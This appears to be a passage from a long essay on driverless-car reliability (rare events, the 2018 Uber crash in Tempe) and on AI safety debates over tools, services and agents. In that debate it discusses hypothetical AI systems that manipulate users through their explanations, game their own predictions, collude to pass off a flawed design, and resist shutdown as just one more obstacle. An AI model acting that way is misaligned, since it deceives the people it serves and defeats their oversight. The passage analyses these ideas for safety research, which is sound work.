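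Either way, the failure is evidence that a reliable driver needs at least a small *causal model*, a model of what affects what, which predicts the results of interventions as well as ordinary correlations. But the dashboard example requires only a quite limited one. The network has to respond to the pedestrian rather than the light, but it doesn't need to predict what the pedestrian will do next, let alone know anything about life beyond driving.

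### The arithmetic of rare events

Even a system that imitates recorded driving perfectly has no example to follow in a situation that the recordings don't contain. Suppose there are 100 kinds of event that a car can't handle, and each occurs once in 10 million miles. The car meets one of them every 10,000,000 ÷ 100 = 100,000 miles. If engineers fix ten kinds completely, 90 remain, and the interval rises to 10,000,000 ÷ 90, or about 111,000 miles. Fixing fifty kinds doubles the original interval, and fixing ninety multiplies it by ten.

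Engineers also have to find rare events before they can fix how the car handles them. *Software Risk and Autonomy* (Koopman, 2018) compares two hypothetical cars, each of which meets a dangerous surprise once per million miles and is tested for a billion miles. The first car faces 100 kinds of surprise, each occurring once in 100 million miles. Testing reveals each kind about ten times, and with luck the engineers fix them all. The second faces 100,000 kinds, each occurring once in 100 billion miles. Testing reveals only about 1 per cent of them, and fixing all of those raises the average distance between surprises from 1 million miles to 1.01 million.

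Before any repairs, the two cars have the same failure rate. Engineers can tell them apart by checking whether the surprises repeat. The first car would meet about a thousand surprises of the same hundred kinds, while nearly all of the second car's surprises would be new. *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), also by Koopman, argues that if real roads resemble the second case, a simple cycle of driving, failing and fixing may never make a car acceptably safe. The car would need to be robust to novelty and detect when something surprising is happening.

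This argument depends on each repair covering only one kind of event. The forum post *What's Hard About Long Tails?* explicitly claims that each rare problem is qualitatively different, so patching one won't fix the others. If a single improvement dealt with 60 of the 100 kinds in the first example, the interval would rise from 100,000 miles to 250,000. Broad knowledge might bring such improvements, but so might a crude rule, such as never driving into anything solid, which covers sofas, fallen trees and escaped horses without distinguishing between them.

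Crude rules are less useful when ordinary things combine in ways that change their meaning. Koopman, in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, asks what a car should do when a person has a hand on the pole of a stop sign. If the pole is fixed in the ground, the car should stop, let the person cross if they want to, and then go. If a road worker is holding a portable sign, the car should wait until the worker turns it to "slow". Every training set contains people, poles and stop signs, but the right response depends on how they are combined. Koopman also counts anything under-represented in the training data as an edge case, however common it is in the real world. His team once found an early perception system that was poor at detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its training data didn't include rain or construction sites.

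### How many miles are enough

Suppose a car has driven N miles without a failure. Its true failure rate p may still not be zero, because it could have been lucky. To find a 95 per cent upper limit, we look for the rate at which a run of luck this long would have a probability of only 5 per cent:

(1 − p)ᴺ = 0.05

For small p, the left-hand side is very close to e^(−pN). Taking logarithms gives pN ≈ −ln 0.05 ≈ 3, so the limit is about 3/N. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. If a car drives three million miles without a failure, we can say with 95 per cent confidence that its failure rate is no higher than about one per million miles.

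In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock applied the same calculation to deaths. Americans suffered 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so a self-driving car would need to cover 3 ÷ 0.0000000109, or about 275 million, miles without a death to show that it was no deadlier than human drivers. A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. If the cars killed people at the human rate, estimating that rate to within 20 per cent would take about 96 deaths and 8.8 billion miles. By 2016 Google's fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode. Injuries are more common, at 77 per 100 million miles, so about four million miles without one would be enough.

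Unlike von Ahn's definition of a solved problem, this method doesn't require anyone to specify how often each situation occurs, because a car on real roads meets situations at their true frequencies. But the result applies only to the car and roads tested. Koopman (2025) warns in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* that every software update or change in the operating environment may invalidate past experience. A company that fixes its car after each surprise may therefore have to start counting again.

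Self-driving cars performed so poorly in the 2010s that the problem was clear without subtle statistics. Banerjee, Jha and colleagues (2018), in *Hands Off the Wheel in Autonomous Vehicles?*, analysed reports on 144 cars that companies tested in California between 2014 and 2017. In 1.1 million miles, the cars had 42 accidents and 5,328 disengagements, in which the automation handed over control or a person took it. That is one disengagement every 210 miles. They calculated that the cars had between 15 and 4,000 times as many accidents per mile as human drivers, depending on the manufacturer. The comparison is rough, since test companies report bumps that ordinary drivers often don't, and other drivers cause many of the collisions.

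### Tempe, March 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo with Uber's modular driving system and a human operator behind the wheel. Its sensors first detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The federal safety board's report, the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), describes what the software did in that time.

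| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None; not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between the two paths above |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
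| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The car's software never labelled the person as a pedestrian. The NTSB wrote that the design "did not include consideration for jaywalking pedestrians", and the software assigned no explicit goal to people away from a crosswalk. It could still predict from their movement that they would cross, but only if it kept labelling them as pedestrians. Every time the label changed, the software discarded the object's past positions, so it kept losing the most important fact, that something had been moving steadily towards the car's lane.

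The car was travelling at 43 mph 1.2 seconds before impact. It needed about 27 metres to stop under the limit Uber had set on automatic braking, and it had roughly 22. Uber had also programmed a one-second pause before any emergency braking, because it worried that the car would react violently to false alarms. The system was not designed to brake hard just to make an unavoidable collision less severe, so after the pause it sounded an alert and planned a gentle slowdown. The operator had been looking down towards her phone for most of the last six seconds. The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause and Uber's inadequate safety culture as the source of several contributing failures.

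People cross roads away from crosswalks every day, so the crash was not a freak event, though it is sometimes described as one. Uber's fleet had driven the route about 50,000 times, and its operators told investigators that they routinely met jaywalkers. Uber used motorised dummies to train operators for such encounters, yet its software had no adequate way to represent jaywalkers. A few months after the crash, Koopman also noted that a pedestrian in the road "is expected", though he thought the main lesson was about keeping safety drivers attentive.

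The repairs did not require general intelligence. Uber changed its software to treat crossing the road as a possible goal for any pedestrian and to keep an object's past positions when its label changed. In the company's simulation, the new software braked more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided the crash. A simpler system might also have saved the woman's life. The Volvo came with an automatic emergency brake, which Uber's software switched off, partly because Volvo's radar and Uber's interfered with each other. When Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements, assuming ideal sensors, the brake avoided a collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. Koopman recommends a similar design, in which a simple checker, built to a high standard, can overrule a complicated system that nobody fully trusts.

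The Uber crash is therefore weak evidence that reliability requires broad knowledge. It is better evidence that a driver needs a decent world model, because the car's main failure was in predicting where a moving object would go. It also shows a weakness of modular design, since misclassifying the object led the car to mispredict its motion. An end-to-end network need not have this weakness, but engineers would find its failures harder to diagnose and correct.

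### What people concluded

Experts drew opposite conclusions from this record. In July 2020 Elon Musk, the head of Tesla, said that no fundamental challenges remained for fully autonomous driving, only many small problems. He expected Tesla to have the basic functionality that year. He may have been right that each problem was small, but a hundred small problems, each rare, can together keep a car unreliable until engineers have solved nearly all of them, and engineers may not have encountered most of them yet.

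Chris Urmson helped lead the Carnegie Mellon team that won DARPA's city race, and later ran Google's project. In 2019 he expected driverless cars to spread gradually over the next 30 to 50 years. Rodney Brooks, the roboticist who had built robots without central maps, argued from that forecast that general AI must be at least as far off as driverless cars, because most adults can learn to drive and a machine with general intelligence should be able to as well.

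The logic is sound if "decades away" refers to the ability to drive. Urmson, however, was forecasting how long driverless cars would take to become widespread, which also depends on factories, laws and prices. A general AI could exist for years before anyone built enough cars for it. Brooks's inference also applies only to machines that cannot drive. If general intelligence is enough for driving, such machines lack it, but a machine that can drive might still be narrow. Companies now run commercial taxis with nobody at the wheel, but we can't infer from that alone whether the cars are generally intelligent.

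Andrej Karpathy led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022. In an October 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he recalled a flawless demonstration ride around Palo Alto in about 2014, in a car from the Google project that became Waymo. At the time, he thought the technology was very close. He now describes the work as a "march of nines", in which a demonstration that works 90 per cent of the time is the first nine, 99 per cent is the second, and each further nine takes the same amount of work. Karpathy guessed that Tesla got through two or three nines in his five years there. He said self-driving was still "not even near done", because few cars were in service, they were expensive, and people in remote centres were helping them.

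His rule fits a simple model in which every kind of event is equally rare and engineers fix each kind when they first see it. The share of kinds they have not yet seen then shrinks by a factor of ten with every fixed number of miles driven. If each kind occurs once in 10 million miles, each nine takes about 23 million miles. But if the events come in layers, each ten times rarer than the one before and carrying a tenth of the risk, every nine takes about ten times as many miles as the last. The work per nine could then stay constant only if engineers learned more from each mile, for example through larger fleets, better simulators, or repairs that cover many events at once.

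Patel suggested that broadly trained models could supply such repairs. He argued that developers had spent much of the decade on robust perception and enough common sense to handle slightly unfamiliar scenes, such as a person waving traffic down another road, and that these models now provide both without special effort. Karpathy wasn't sure how much they provide without extra work, because they remain fallible and have many gaps. But he acknowledged that a special-purpose system may in some sense be harder to build, because it doesn't come from a more general system that developers are already training at scale.

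## 2012–2019: the case for tools and services over agents

In 2012, AI safety researchers began to argue about whether a very capable AI needs to act on its own. Holden Karnofsky helped run GiveWell, a charity evaluator that was often asked to assess the Singularity Institute, a small charity concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. The institute expected a future AI to have a *utility function*, a rule that scores every outcome, and to reshape the world to get the highest score it could. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) objected that the institute had neglected a safer kind of machine, which he called "tool AI".

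His example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes on things like distance and likely traffic and displays the best one. A driver who dislikes it can change the settings and look at another. Karnofsky described the difference between a tool and an agent as a difference in the second of two steps:

1. Both calculate which action would maximise some quantity, given a fixed set of data.
2. A tool shows the user that action, its likely results and some alternatives. An agent carries the action out.

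Karnofsky thought programmers could separate these steps in nearly all modern software. If so, they could leave out the instruction to act and have a powerful adviser with no reason to deceive anyone. Some people objected that even an adviser must gather data, which is a kind of action. He replied that a tool could recommend what data to collect, and that people could let it collect some kinds by itself once they had seen this work. Others expected developers to build agents anyway, in a race for power. He answered that developers that reckless would ignore safety theory too, so the remedy was security measures to stop them.

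Karnofsky was writing about general AI, and his scheme suits route planning much better than braking. A car at 40 mph covers about 18 metres a second. If a person takes two seconds to read and approve a recommendation to brake, the car travels about 36 metres in that time, which is further than the Uber car in Tempe needed to stop.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the institute, replied a month later. He allowed that tool AI might be the best design, but he thought it was much harder to build safely than it sounded. Even a route planner uses search methods that ignore most routes, and it may return one that is only nearly the best. For harder problems, finding a good answer takes research. Computer scientists took 15 years to prove that some positions of a Rubik's Cube need at least 20 moves, and another 15 to produce a program that solves any position in 20 or fewer. A tool that could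 improve on work like that would have to do original computer science and write its own code, even if it only gave people advice.

Yudkowsky also saw a problem with showing the user a plan, a step that looks harmless. A chess computer's reason for moving a pawn is a tree of billions of positions, so any explanation a person can follow must leave out nearly all of it. If the program selects the explanation by predicting what the user will believe or do, it is choosing words for their effect on a person. In an example he adapted from a reader, a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease, and the program answers that he will certainly die of it soon. The patient kills himself, so the disease is gone and the treatment cost nothing. A program that chose its answer to produce this result would be goal-directed, even though it only printed text.

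### Why agents might win

Karnofsky also assumed that people would be content with advice. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), the pseudonymous writer Gwern argued that they wouldn't be, because agents would be faster and, less obviously, more intelligent.

The argument about speed rests on Amdahl's law, a rule about how much a process gains when only part of it gets faster. If a person takes up a share h of the time for each decision, and engineers make the rest s times faster, the whole process speeds up by a factor of

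1 / (h + (1 − h)/s).

When h is one half, this can never exceed 2, however fast the machine becomes. So the better the machine, the more a company gains by removing the person. The person may also stop improving the result. In "advanced chess", where people and programs play as a team, people at first helped by choosing among the program's suggestions. According to Gwern, from about 2007 human errors, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square, increasingly decided games.

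*Tools want to become agents* reaches a similar conclusion by considering what a tool AI would recommend. Suppose a manager asks one for the best plan to run a delivery company with the resources available. Those resources include the AI itself, which may be better at running the company than anyone on the staff. The best plan may therefore be to put the AI in charge, and if so, a tool that answers accurately would recommend it.

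Gwern's other argument is that learning and reasoning involve choices, so a system that learns to make those choices well will learn and reason better. A network can choose which part of an image to examine closely, how long to work on a hard case and, during training, which examples to study next. Suppose an engineer knows that a van stalls in some depth of water under a metre, and wants to find that depth to within a millimetre. If she tests depths at random, she needs about 2,000 tests before the nearest results on either side of the answer are, on average, a millimetre apart. If she always tests the middle of the remaining range, she needs only ten, because halving a metre ten times leaves less than a millimetre. Gwern cites similar theoretical results, in which the number of examples needed for an error of ε falls from roughly 1/ε to roughly log(1/ε).

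The most important part of this argument for open environments is about gaps in the data. Experts avoid the worst mistakes, so recordings of experts don't show what those mistakes look like or how to recover from them. Gwern concludes that a tool trained on such recordings might be safe in the sense of not being an agent, yet "dumb as soon as it goes outside of routine use". Ross and Bagnell had found the same weakness in cars that copy human drivers.

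Gwern uses "agent" very broadly. In this sense, a network that processes a blurred traffic light more closely is making a choice, but it isn't pursuing a goal in the street. The system that chooses what to learn also need not be the system that drives. With DAgger, a training method in which an expert corrects a half-trained system, engineers collect the informative mistakes, and the finished car can run a fixed program. Gwern's argument is good evidence that a person or system should explore during development, but weaker evidence that the car on the road should be an agent.

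### Drexler's services

That separation between developing a system and using it is central to the most detailed case against general agents. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019), a long technical report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, sets out a proposal called comprehensive AI services, or CAIS. Drexler was already known for his work on nanotechnology, and the AI researcher Richard Ngo observes in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019) that he had taken a similar position in that field, favouring precise manufacturing over machines that copy themselves.

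For Drexler, a service is a task performed for a client, who may be a person or another program. Rohin Shah's 2019 summary, also called *Reframing Superintelligence*, defines it as work on a particular task that produces a result of limited scope with limited time and computing power. For example, a program that translates a letter produces one letter in another language, works within a fixed limit on computing power, and finishes in seconds, with no further goal to pursue.

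The definition puts no limit on what the service knows. Drexler thinks a translation program would benefit from deep knowledge of history, psychology, chemistry and much else, as Bar-Hillel had argued in 1960. But it would still turn one piece of text into another, however much it knew. He therefore accepts that some narrow tasks need very broad knowledge but denies that this knowledge makes a system pursue wider aims.

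He is equally unworried about world models. His examples of useful services include programs that predict the next state of the world from the present one, the outcome of an action, and whether people would approve of that outcome. He imagines a car that uses such predictions to drive a passenger to a chosen address. It might predict better than any human what people would think of driving through a funeral procession, but its task would still be limited to taking passengers where they ask to go.

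No fixed list of services can cover everything people will want, so Drexler includes the service of developing new services. When a client makes a request, these development services would work out what the client wants, ask questions, propose designs, train and test a system, monitor it in use and improve it. They could also build better development services. Drexler calls this apparent regress "loopy, not infinite", since software tools already help people write better software tools.

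General intelligence then belongs to the whole collection of services. No single service can do everything, but the collection can add one for each new kind of task. Drexler thinks this removes the main reason for building a general agent, because the services could do any job that people might give it. Progress could still be very fast, because if AI can automate every human task, it can automate every task in AI research without any one program rewriting itself.

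Drexler does not object to agents as such. He describes self-driving cars as agents and expects people to want many systems that plan and act. But he treats agents as one kind of product that a development process can deliver. The process doesn't have to be an agent, and its products don't need the ability to redesign themselves.

Drexler's case for safety depends on AI systems having bounded tasks. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had argued in *Superintelligence* (2014) that a wide range of goals would give an AI reason to preserve itself and gather resources. Drexler replies that this holds for goals that extend indefinitely into the future. A program whose task is to translate one sentence has no reason to keep itself running afterward. A separate dispute arose over whether competent systems tend to develop wider goals anyway.

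Drexler also denies that a large set of services would act like one big agent. Services can compete, and some can check the others' work. Suppose several differently trained programs propose designs for a bridge and several others look for flaws. An attempt to collude in passing off a bad design fails if a single critic exposes it, and programs that keep no memory between tasks have little chance to collude.

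### Learning and competence

People often call a child intelligent for learning quickly and an expert intelligent for performing well. Drexler argues that the usual definitions of superintelligence conflate these two abilities. They are hard to separate in humans, but he imagines an expert who can no longer form long-term memories. She would still solve difficult problems brilliantly, and we would still call her intelligent.

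Software developers routinely separate learning from performing a task. A learning algorithm adjusts a network during training, and engineers then release a fixed version that performs the task without learning further. In reinforcement learning, the training algorithm uses rewards to adjust the system, and the finished system runs without them. A self-driving car can therefore drive very well without being able to learn, because the learning happens at a development centre.

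The arrangement has a large practical advantage, since cars can share experience in a way that people can't. Drexler points out that a fleet of N cars gathers a given amount of experience N times as fast as one car, and that its owners can spread the cost of training over all N. If engineers correct each new error, such as mistaking a white lorry for the sky, soon after it first appears, the chance that any particular car will suffer it is about 1/N.

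Central learning also reduces how much human help a fleet needs. If cars learned alone, each one might have to ask a person about every unfamiliar road sign. In a fleet that learns centrally, one car asks and the rest receive the answer in the next update. Engineers can also test a fixed version before release, whereas a car that kept changing itself would give them nothing stable to test.

### A delivery network in a flood

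Suppose a company delivers parcels in a river valley, including medicines that must stay cold. A human manager would treat the deliveries as one open-ended job, but a designer following Drexler could divide the job into services. A flood then closes the bridge to a small town overnight.

| Service | Its bounded task | During the flood |
|---|---|---|
| Driving | Take one van along one route | Detects deep water, stops and reports it |
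| Routing | Plan today's routes on the open roads | Removes the bridge and finds a 90-mile detour |
| Customer messages | Answer questions about one parcel | Passes on a question about late insulin |
| Approval prediction | Estimate how people would judge a plan | Rates late insulin as far worse than late shoes |
| Monitoring | Compare results with expectations | Warns that the insulin will arrive warm |
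| Coordination | Match each job to a suitable service | Must recognise that the detour is no solution |
| Development | Build and test new services | Designs a service for sending urgent parcels by boat |

The driving service encounters the flood first and has perhaps two seconds to respond, which is too little time for the development service to help. It has to rely on what it learned before the flood and on its fallback, which is to stop. For the routing service, almost nothing about the flood is new, because a closed road is an ordinary input whatever the cause.

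The coordinator makes the hardest decision. If it accepts the detour, a diabetic patient will receive useless insulin even though every service did its job properly. McCarthy made a similar complaint about MYCIN, the medical program that prescribed a drug for cholera without considering that the patient might die first. A coordinator can ask for help only if it recognizes that something is missing, which requires knowing that insulin spoils and why a patient can't wait.

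If the coordinator does recognise the problem, a person decides what to do that morning. The duty manager might ring a rescue team that has a boat. Meanwhile, the development service can start on a lasting solution. It asks the manager whether medicines should always come first, drafts a procedure, tests it on records of earlier floods and submits it for approval, so the company has a service for the job by the next flood.

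In this design, general intelligence is available at every stage, but not always quickly. The van has seconds to respond, the manager has hours, and the development service may need days.

### Whether services can compete

Ngo worried about the coordinator and discussed a similar service, an "overseer". He argued that to combine modules well on new tasks, the overseer would need a broad understanding of the world, strong planning, and permission to run for as long as its plans took. If it were goal-directed, it could use all the other services for its own purposes. Ngo guessed that Drexler would divide the overseer into bounded services too. In that case, they disagreed about how well the divided version would perform.

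Ngo expected a system of services to perform badly. He argued, roughly, that powerful services are hard to make safe individually, while weak ones are hard to combine into something that can compete with a single agent. His example of a job that can't be divided among services was the essay he was writing. He had to keep in mind a general impression of Drexler's ideas, formed from conversations and reading, and revise it as he wrote. He couldn't see how one service would hold that impression while another wrote the sentences.

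Ngo accepted that a general AI might have parts, as a brain does, but he doubted that people could specify those parts, or even understand them, without losing performance. A service in Drexler's sense must do a known task. If any useful piece of computation counted as a service, each lobe of the human brain would be one, and dividing an AI into services would not make it safer.

Uber's modular driving software gives Ngo's argument some support, because it discarded information that a network trained end to end might have kept. Shah drew the same lesson from computer vision and language, where end-to-end training had beaten systems that people had divided into stages. He agreed with Drexler that services would probably come first, but expected a single general agent to outperform them at most tasks once someone could build it.

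Drexler replied that end-to-end training is a good way to make a service. Engineers can train a whole driving system as one opaque network, as long as they know its inputs, outputs and purpose. He found it much less plausible that they would train one undifferentiated system to drive, hold witty conversations and do AI research. At the time, researchers had trouble transferring skills even between similar video games. He also argued that developers usually start with separate abilities, such as vision and planning, and combine them into something broader, rather than starting with a unified mind and dividing it.

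Drexler's reply is fairly convincing for driving. The success of end-to-end training is a reason to make the driving service larger, and perhaps to merge perception, prediction and steering, but it isn't a reason to make the service able to run the company too. On the wider question, his evidence soon became outdated. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, written more than four years later, faults his report for neglecting foundation models, which developers train once on broad data and then adapt to many tasks.

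Another reason Ngo expected unification was that many services might need similar abilities, since people use most of the same mental abilities for most of what they do. Building those abilities separately for each service would be wasteful. A single system that picked up new tasks as quickly as a person would also avoid retraining. In the delivery company, the coordinator, the message service and the approval predictor all need information about why insulin is urgent. But they could share that information without sharing a goal, for instance by querying the same predictive model.

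Gwern's argument about speed applies more to some of such a company's decisions than to others. Drexler accepts that competition will push people to hand over "tactical" decisions, where reaction time counts, to AI. He thinks strategic decisions are different, because the stakes are higher, speed matters less and people have time to compare the options. Braking is tactical and opening a new depot is strategic. Many decisions fall in between, such as how to reroute 200 vans every few minutes during a flood. A manager who insisted on approving each of those changes would soon be approving them without reading them.

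### Hidden planners

Even a bounded service may contain a planner that nobody intended to build. Gwern warned that an intelligent tool would need internal search and planning to answer hard questions, and that these processes might produce dangerous strategies. For example, a routing program that estimates tomorrow's traffic might make its estimates more accurate by sending enough vans down one road to make the traffic there predictable.

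Drexler's main reply is that training can remove such behaviour, leaving an efficient component with "no spare time to daydream about world domination". If training penalises a system for the computation it uses, he argues, it will tend to eliminate planning that doesn't help with the task, just as the designers of a racing car leave out room for fifty passengers.

This method works best against planning that is useless to the task. It is less effective against the routing program's trick, which improves the program's score. Drexler would add a penalty for unwanted side effects, which would help if the designers could measure those effects. The method also doesn't remove planning from services whose job is to plan. The coordinator needs to consider boats, rescue teams and substitute suppliers, and training it to use less computation by ignoring them would make it worse at its job.

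Shah raised a further doubt about the separation of learning from competence. Even when nobody is adjusting its network, a system may learn or plan while it is working, particularly if it can store notes in an external memory. The notes would change its later behavior, so testing the released version wouldn't reveal everything it might do. Engineers can limit this by erasing the memory after each task, as Drexler suggests, but that would make the system less competent in an open environment. A van with no record of which streets were under water ten minutes ago may drive back into them.

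### From safe services to an agent

Drexler's safeguards also depend on people keeping the services separate. In the comments on Shah's summary, Wei Dai, a frequent contributor to AI safety debates, asked why someone wouldn't assemble a general agent from the available services as soon as that became possible. He imagined a planning service that normally writes plans for people to read, and someone in a hurry who sends the plans directly to other machines instead. If the task were to cure cancer, those machines could carry out a plan that technically succeeds by wiping out humanity.

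The delivery company could make the same change with very little work:

1. The monitoring service reports the state of the network.
2. A planning service proposes the actions that it predicts will most increase profit.
3. The driving, pricing and message services carry them out.
4. The monitoring service reports the results, and the planning service tries again.

If the planner's predictions change, its actions now change with no person involved. The company now has a goal-directed system, although each program in it still performs the task engineers tested it for. Ngo thought companies would move in this direction to save time and money, until the chief executive could no longer improve on the AI's advice and became unnecessary. He reports that Drexler agreed this was dangerous and considered it more relevant than other threats.

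Shah replied to Wei Dai that in a world of services, the dangerous strategy would appear in a plan that people could inspect, rather than in the hidden workings of an agent. He felt that this made the problem easier but admitted that he couldn't quite say why. Wei Dai called this an important point that Drexler had not argued convincingly, and Shah agreed that the arguments weren't strong enough to settle it for everyone.

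Drexler concedes much of this in the report. He writes that there is "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents, that services would make dangerous agents easier to build, and that someone probably will build a general agent unless others prevent it. He also warns that services may interact to produce unplanned agent-like behaviour. Researchers have since studied this possibility in teams of AI agents. He hopes that by the time such agents appear, people will have powerful services for detecting and containing them. Wei Dai questioned the timing, because the first people able to build those defences might be able to build the agent at about the same time.

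These exchanges took place soon after the report appeared in January 2019, and were friendly despite the disagreements. Ngo expected services to replace people in most intellectually difficult jobs well before anyone built a superhuman general agent, and gave self-driving cars as an example. He valued CAIS more as a research programme than as a forecast. *Comprehensive AI services*, a reading list on the topic, also includes a review that Scott Alexander published that August on his blog, Slate Star Codex. Alexander took Drexler to be asking what would happen if future AI resembled present AI but worked better, so that a superhuman translation program, for example, would still only translate.

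### Novelty and the first encounter

Most of this debate concerned superintelligence, and an argument can be right about that without being much use to a company that runs driverless taxis. Drexler's case that society can do without a general agent rests largely on incentives and on how engineers organise software. But a driverless car's reliability in an open environment depends on how it handles a situation no one prepared it for, in the few seconds before anyone can help.

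His most useful suggestion is that an event may be rare in one setting and common in another. A system trained only on roads may hardly ever see a child run after a ball, but this happens often in playgrounds. A separate service trained on children's behavior could give the driving system predictions it would struggle to learn from driving data. The system could then handle more rare events without waiting for accidents to learn from. This supports the claim that reliability needs broad knowledge, but the car needs no goal beyond completing the journey. Developers still have to anticipate which other settings are relevant, and they will miss some.

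For the remaining surprises, Drexler relies on shared experience. Suppose 100,000 cars each drive 10,000 miles a year, or a billion miles in total. Koopman's two imaginary cars drove that far in testing, so a year would be enough to deal with his 100 kinds of surprise. With his 100,000 much rarer kinds, the fleet would meet only about a tenth in ten years, and fixing all of those perfectly would still leave about nine-tenths of the danger.

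Shared learning also doesn't help the first car to meet each kind of surprise. A car's 1/N chance of being first matters little if there are few kinds of surprise, but with 100,000 kinds the small chances add up. The first car needs either a fallback that works or enough understanding to improvise. Stopping is often an adequate fallback for a delivery van on a quiet street, but it is the worst available choice on a level crossing with a train coming, and the car has to understand why stopping there is dangerous.

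Drexler's use of optimisation to make services safe can make this problem worse. If training penalises every unneeded ability, the situations in the training data determine which abilities count as needed. Knowledge about level crossings, funerals or floods may be useless in a million ordinary journeys, so training may remove it, and the car will lack it when it is needed. Developers could choose to keep such knowledge, as Drexler would in his translation program. They would then have a system with one job and a great deal of knowledge that it almost never used, and they could learn little from its ordinary performance about how it would behave when it used that knowledge.

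## 2018–2026: whether competence brings goals of its own

A delivery van that stops at floodwater is safe, but the parcel arrives late. A better van would try another street, and if a fallen tree blocked that one, it would try a third or ask someone to move the tree. The more kinds of trouble it could get past, the more it would behave as though it wanted to deliver the parcel. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (the present name of the Singularity Institute), thinks that this sort of competence and goal-directedness are nearly the same thing. His 2023 essay, *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things*, makes an argument with roughly five steps:

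1. In a large and surprising world, obstacles keep appearing that nobody planned for.
2. A system that reliably reaches an outcome anyway must keep steering back towards it, from many situations and by many routes.
3. Steering back towards an outcome, whatever gets in the way, is what goal-directed behaviour consists of.
4. The outcome that the system steers towards need not be the one its makers had in mind.
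5. If its makers notice this and try to switch it off, they are one more obstacle, and the system is good at getting past obstacles.

Soares uses "wanting" only to describe behaviour. Nobody would say that a blender wants to blend apples, but if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in, people might start to talk about its goals without knowing anything about how it works inside. He supports the fourth step with an example from evolution. Early humans wanted food, warmth and admiring friends, and these wants led them to have many surviving children. Before humans invented contraception, an alien observer might have concluded that they were trying to maximise their descendants.

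The last step is about *instrumental goals*, such as staying switched on, which help with almost any other goal. Bostrom (2012) argued that intelligent agents would tend to share such goals, and that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal. If both claims are right, we can't rely on an intelligent agent to have good final goals, but we can partly predict what it will do to achieve whatever goals it has.

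Soares calls the link between competence and wanting almost a tautology. The second and third steps do come close to being true by definition, but the fifth does not. Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, objected in the comments on the essay that the fifth step relies on a different kind of wanting. If a system "wants" something only in the sense that it finds good ways to get whatever a user asks for, the user can change what it wants by asking for something else. Arguments about AI risk depend on wants that people can't control and that a system would protect by undermining people's tests.

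One reply to Christiano, drawing on an earlier comment by Soares, argued that nobody can write out a full plan for a long project in advance, because it would need a branch for every possible result of every experiment. Whatever does the planning therefore has to stay involved. Another commenter saw no problem with this, because a person could ask "which action would most increase X?" again whenever something changed. That works for a research project, but a machine that must react several times a second would need software to ask the question and carry out the answer. The combined system would then be goal-directed even if the part that answers questions isn't. The delivery company's system in the previous section became goal-directed in this way when the company connected its planning service directly to its vans.

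### What the coherence theorems prove

Some people thought mathematics could supply the missing step. Suppose a program would pay a penny to swap an apple for a cherry, another to swap the cherry for a banana, and a third to swap the banana for an apple. After three swaps it has its apple back and is three pence poorer. *Coherence theorems* show, under various assumptions, that the way to avoid such losses is to rank outcomes consistently and, where results are uncertain, to choose as if maximising the average value of some utility function. A superintelligence would presumably avoid such losses, so, the argument goes, it will maximise a utility function, and machines that do that are dangerous.

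Shah, in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior* (2018), showed that the conclusion doesn't follow. Take any system at all, and let *h* be everything that has happened so far and *a* its next action. Define

U(h, a) = 1 if the system would do *a* after *h*, and 0 otherwise.

The system scores 1 at every step, the highest possible score, so it maximises U. A robot that only twitches maximises a function of this kind. If every possible system maximises some utility function, we cannot judge whether a machine is dangerous from the fact that it maximises one.

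Shah's construction works because U scores actions as well as their results. Requiring utility to depend only on outcomes makes it harder to count the twitching robot as a utility maximizer, but it also assumes that the system cares about outcomes, which is the point in dispute. That assumption may still be true. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, argued that coherence pushes systems toward goal-directed behavior without guaranteeing it. Training can do the same, because developers who score a system on later results will mark it down for going round in circles. In *AI safety without goal-directed behavior* (2019), Shah thought that a superintelligent system would quite likely be goal-directed by default, because goal-directed systems are economically efficient. But he argued that developers could look for efficient alternatives, since no theorem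 rules them out.

He offered a better test of goal-directedness in *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior*, using two hypothetical programs that play noughts and crosses perfectly. One reads the rules and searches for the best move, while the other looks up its move in a table. They play identically until someone changes the rules so that three in a row loses. The search program still plays perfectly, but the table's old moves now lose to any attentive opponent. The example gives Soares some support, because open environments keep changing in ways that make old tables wrong.

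### Thermostats, chess programs and short horizons

A thermostat also steers back to an outcome from many starting points. The room returns to 20°C after someone opens a window or lights the oven. A thermostat isn't an agent by Kenton and colleagues' test, but it fits Soares's description fairly well. It is harmless because it can correct only disturbances that the heater can offset. If a fuse blows, it keeps signalling to a heater that has no power. A device that kept the room warm despite blown fuses, unpaid gas bills and tenants who preferred it cold would be much closer to the determined blender. So the thermostat is a counterexample to the idea that all robust systems are dangerous, but we can't infer much from it about systems that have to handle surprises of every kind.

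Chess programs are a harder case for Soares because they plan far ahead. He accepts that they show a certain kind of wanting, since they steer towards checkmate however the opponent moves. But as one of his commenters observed, a chess program does nothing if a person flips the board over, because its plans include only legal moves.

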